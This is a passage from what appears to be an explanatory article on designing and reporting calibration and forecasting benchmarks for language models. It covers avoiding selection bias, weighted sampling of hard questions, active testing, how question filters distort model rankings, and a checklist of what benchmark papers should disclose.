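The simplest way to protect a forecasting test is to write the questions before the events and wait for the outcomes. For tests on past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could already have confirmed the answer, whatever it turned out to be. On 1 December 2026, a tester could use "Will this company report a profit for 2025?" if the accounts would be out by then whatever they showed. The tester could not use "Will this country hold a referendum before 2030?", even if the referendum had already taken place, because nobody could yet have confirmed a "no".

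The rule's drawback is that it throws out questions with known answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a deadline in 2036, it excludes all 1,000, including the 40 that had resolved "yes". It also doesn't remove the bias caused by surprising events or by wording that hints at the answer. The questions should therefore come from people or systems that couldn't know the outcome, and the tester must not select questions based on how they turned out.

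Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Many events in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain, and answered every related question accordingly, would have had about an even chance of doing extremely well. If many forecasters take the same test, the top scorer may well be an overconfident one who got lucky. New questions about 2025 could expose this only if the forecasts started from a date when the election was no longer in doubt.

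### Are random questions too easy?

The strongest models get most ordinary questions right, so a random sample may contain few errors to learn from. For example, the four best models scored between 0.18 and 0.36 on Burkert and colleagues' benchmark, but between 0.89 and 0.94 on the sentences the researchers left out of it, too close together to rank with much confidence.

For calibration, though, an easy test is still informative. If a model is right on 98% of the questions that people ask, it can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average, which its users would want to know. It can also be badly underconfident, as o3 was on simple maths problems.

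Testers who want a harder test can define a harder population of questions without looking at anyone's answers. They could use every question from a set of graduate exams, or narrow the range of answers that counts as right, as Michael and colleagues did with ages at death.

Testers can also draw hard questions more often, as long as they know each question's chance of being drawn. For example, 500 of 10,000 questions might come from a specialist exam. If a model is calibrated on the other 9,500 but has 80% confidence and 50% accuracy on the specialist ones, it is overconfident by 1.5 points across all 10,000. A random sample of 100 would include only about five specialist questions. If the tester instead draws 50 from each group, the raw overconfidence score is about 15 points, but counting each specialist answer as 10 questions and each of the others as 190 brings the score back to about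 1.5. The tester also has 50 answers for measuring the 30-point gap on specialist questions.

*Active Testing* (2021) develops this idea into a general method. The tester predicts which questions will be most informative, sets the odds of drawing each one accordingly, and then corrects the result for those odds. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a small random sample is unbiased but imprecise, while a sample drawn with uneven odds is biased unless the tester makes the correction. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) makes explicit that the method estimates the result only for the pool of questions the tester starts with. If that pool has already been filtered, the corrected score is accurate only for questions that pass the filter.

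### Do comparisons between models survive?

A filter that makes every model look overconfident will often also change how they rank on calibration, even if it treats all models alike. For example, if one model reports 95% confidence on every question and is right on 90%, it is overconfident by 5 points. A weaker model that reports 60% and is right on 60% is perfectly calibrated. After a filter with a selection ratio of 4, the first model is right on 69% and looks overconfident by 26 points. The second is right on 27% and looks overconfident by 33 points, so the better-calibrated model gets the worse score.

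In practice, filters affect some models more than others, as the results for Meta's and xAI's models show. Paleka and colleagues accept that some flaws in forecasting tests may leave rankings unchanged, but note that models can exploit those flaws to different degrees. Sun and colleagues' guarantee applies to rankings by accuracy, and only when the benchmark and its target differ in difficulty alone.

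A filtered test favours whichever of two prompts for the same model produces lower stated confidence, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a model is right on 80% of ordinary questions and 50% of filtered ones. On the filtered test, a prompt that makes it report 60% confidence will beat one that makes it report 80%, and a developer who chooses the winner ends up with a model that is underconfident by 20 points in ordinary use. AUROC comparisons are more robust, because a constant selection ratio leaves AUROC unchanged.

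### What a benchmark paper should report

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers describe and justify how they sampled a benchmark's problems and, if they didn't sample at random, discuss how far their conclusions generalise. For a calibration test, readers also need more specific information:

- **Population:** which questions the test stands for, and how the builders drew from them.
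- **Selection:** how many questions the authors tried and kept, which models filtered them, how many attempts each model had, and whether authors could rewrite a question and try again.
- **Control sample:** each model's accuracy and confidence on a random sample of unfiltered questions, next to its results on the finished test.
- **Relatives of the filter:** which tested models took part in the filtering or belong to the same family as one that did.
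- **Answer keys:** the estimated error rate among the questions that survived the filter. If a model did the marking, readers need to know which one, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to mark weaker models too generously.
- **Missing answers:** how many responses the researchers couldn't score. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. The paper warns that models may fail to give a usable answer more often when they are unsure, which would make the rest look too confident.
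- **Precision:** the number of answers at each confidence level, with a margin of error.
- **Dates, for forecasts:** when someone wrote each question, when the model answered it, and the earliest date on which anyone could have confirmed every possible answer.
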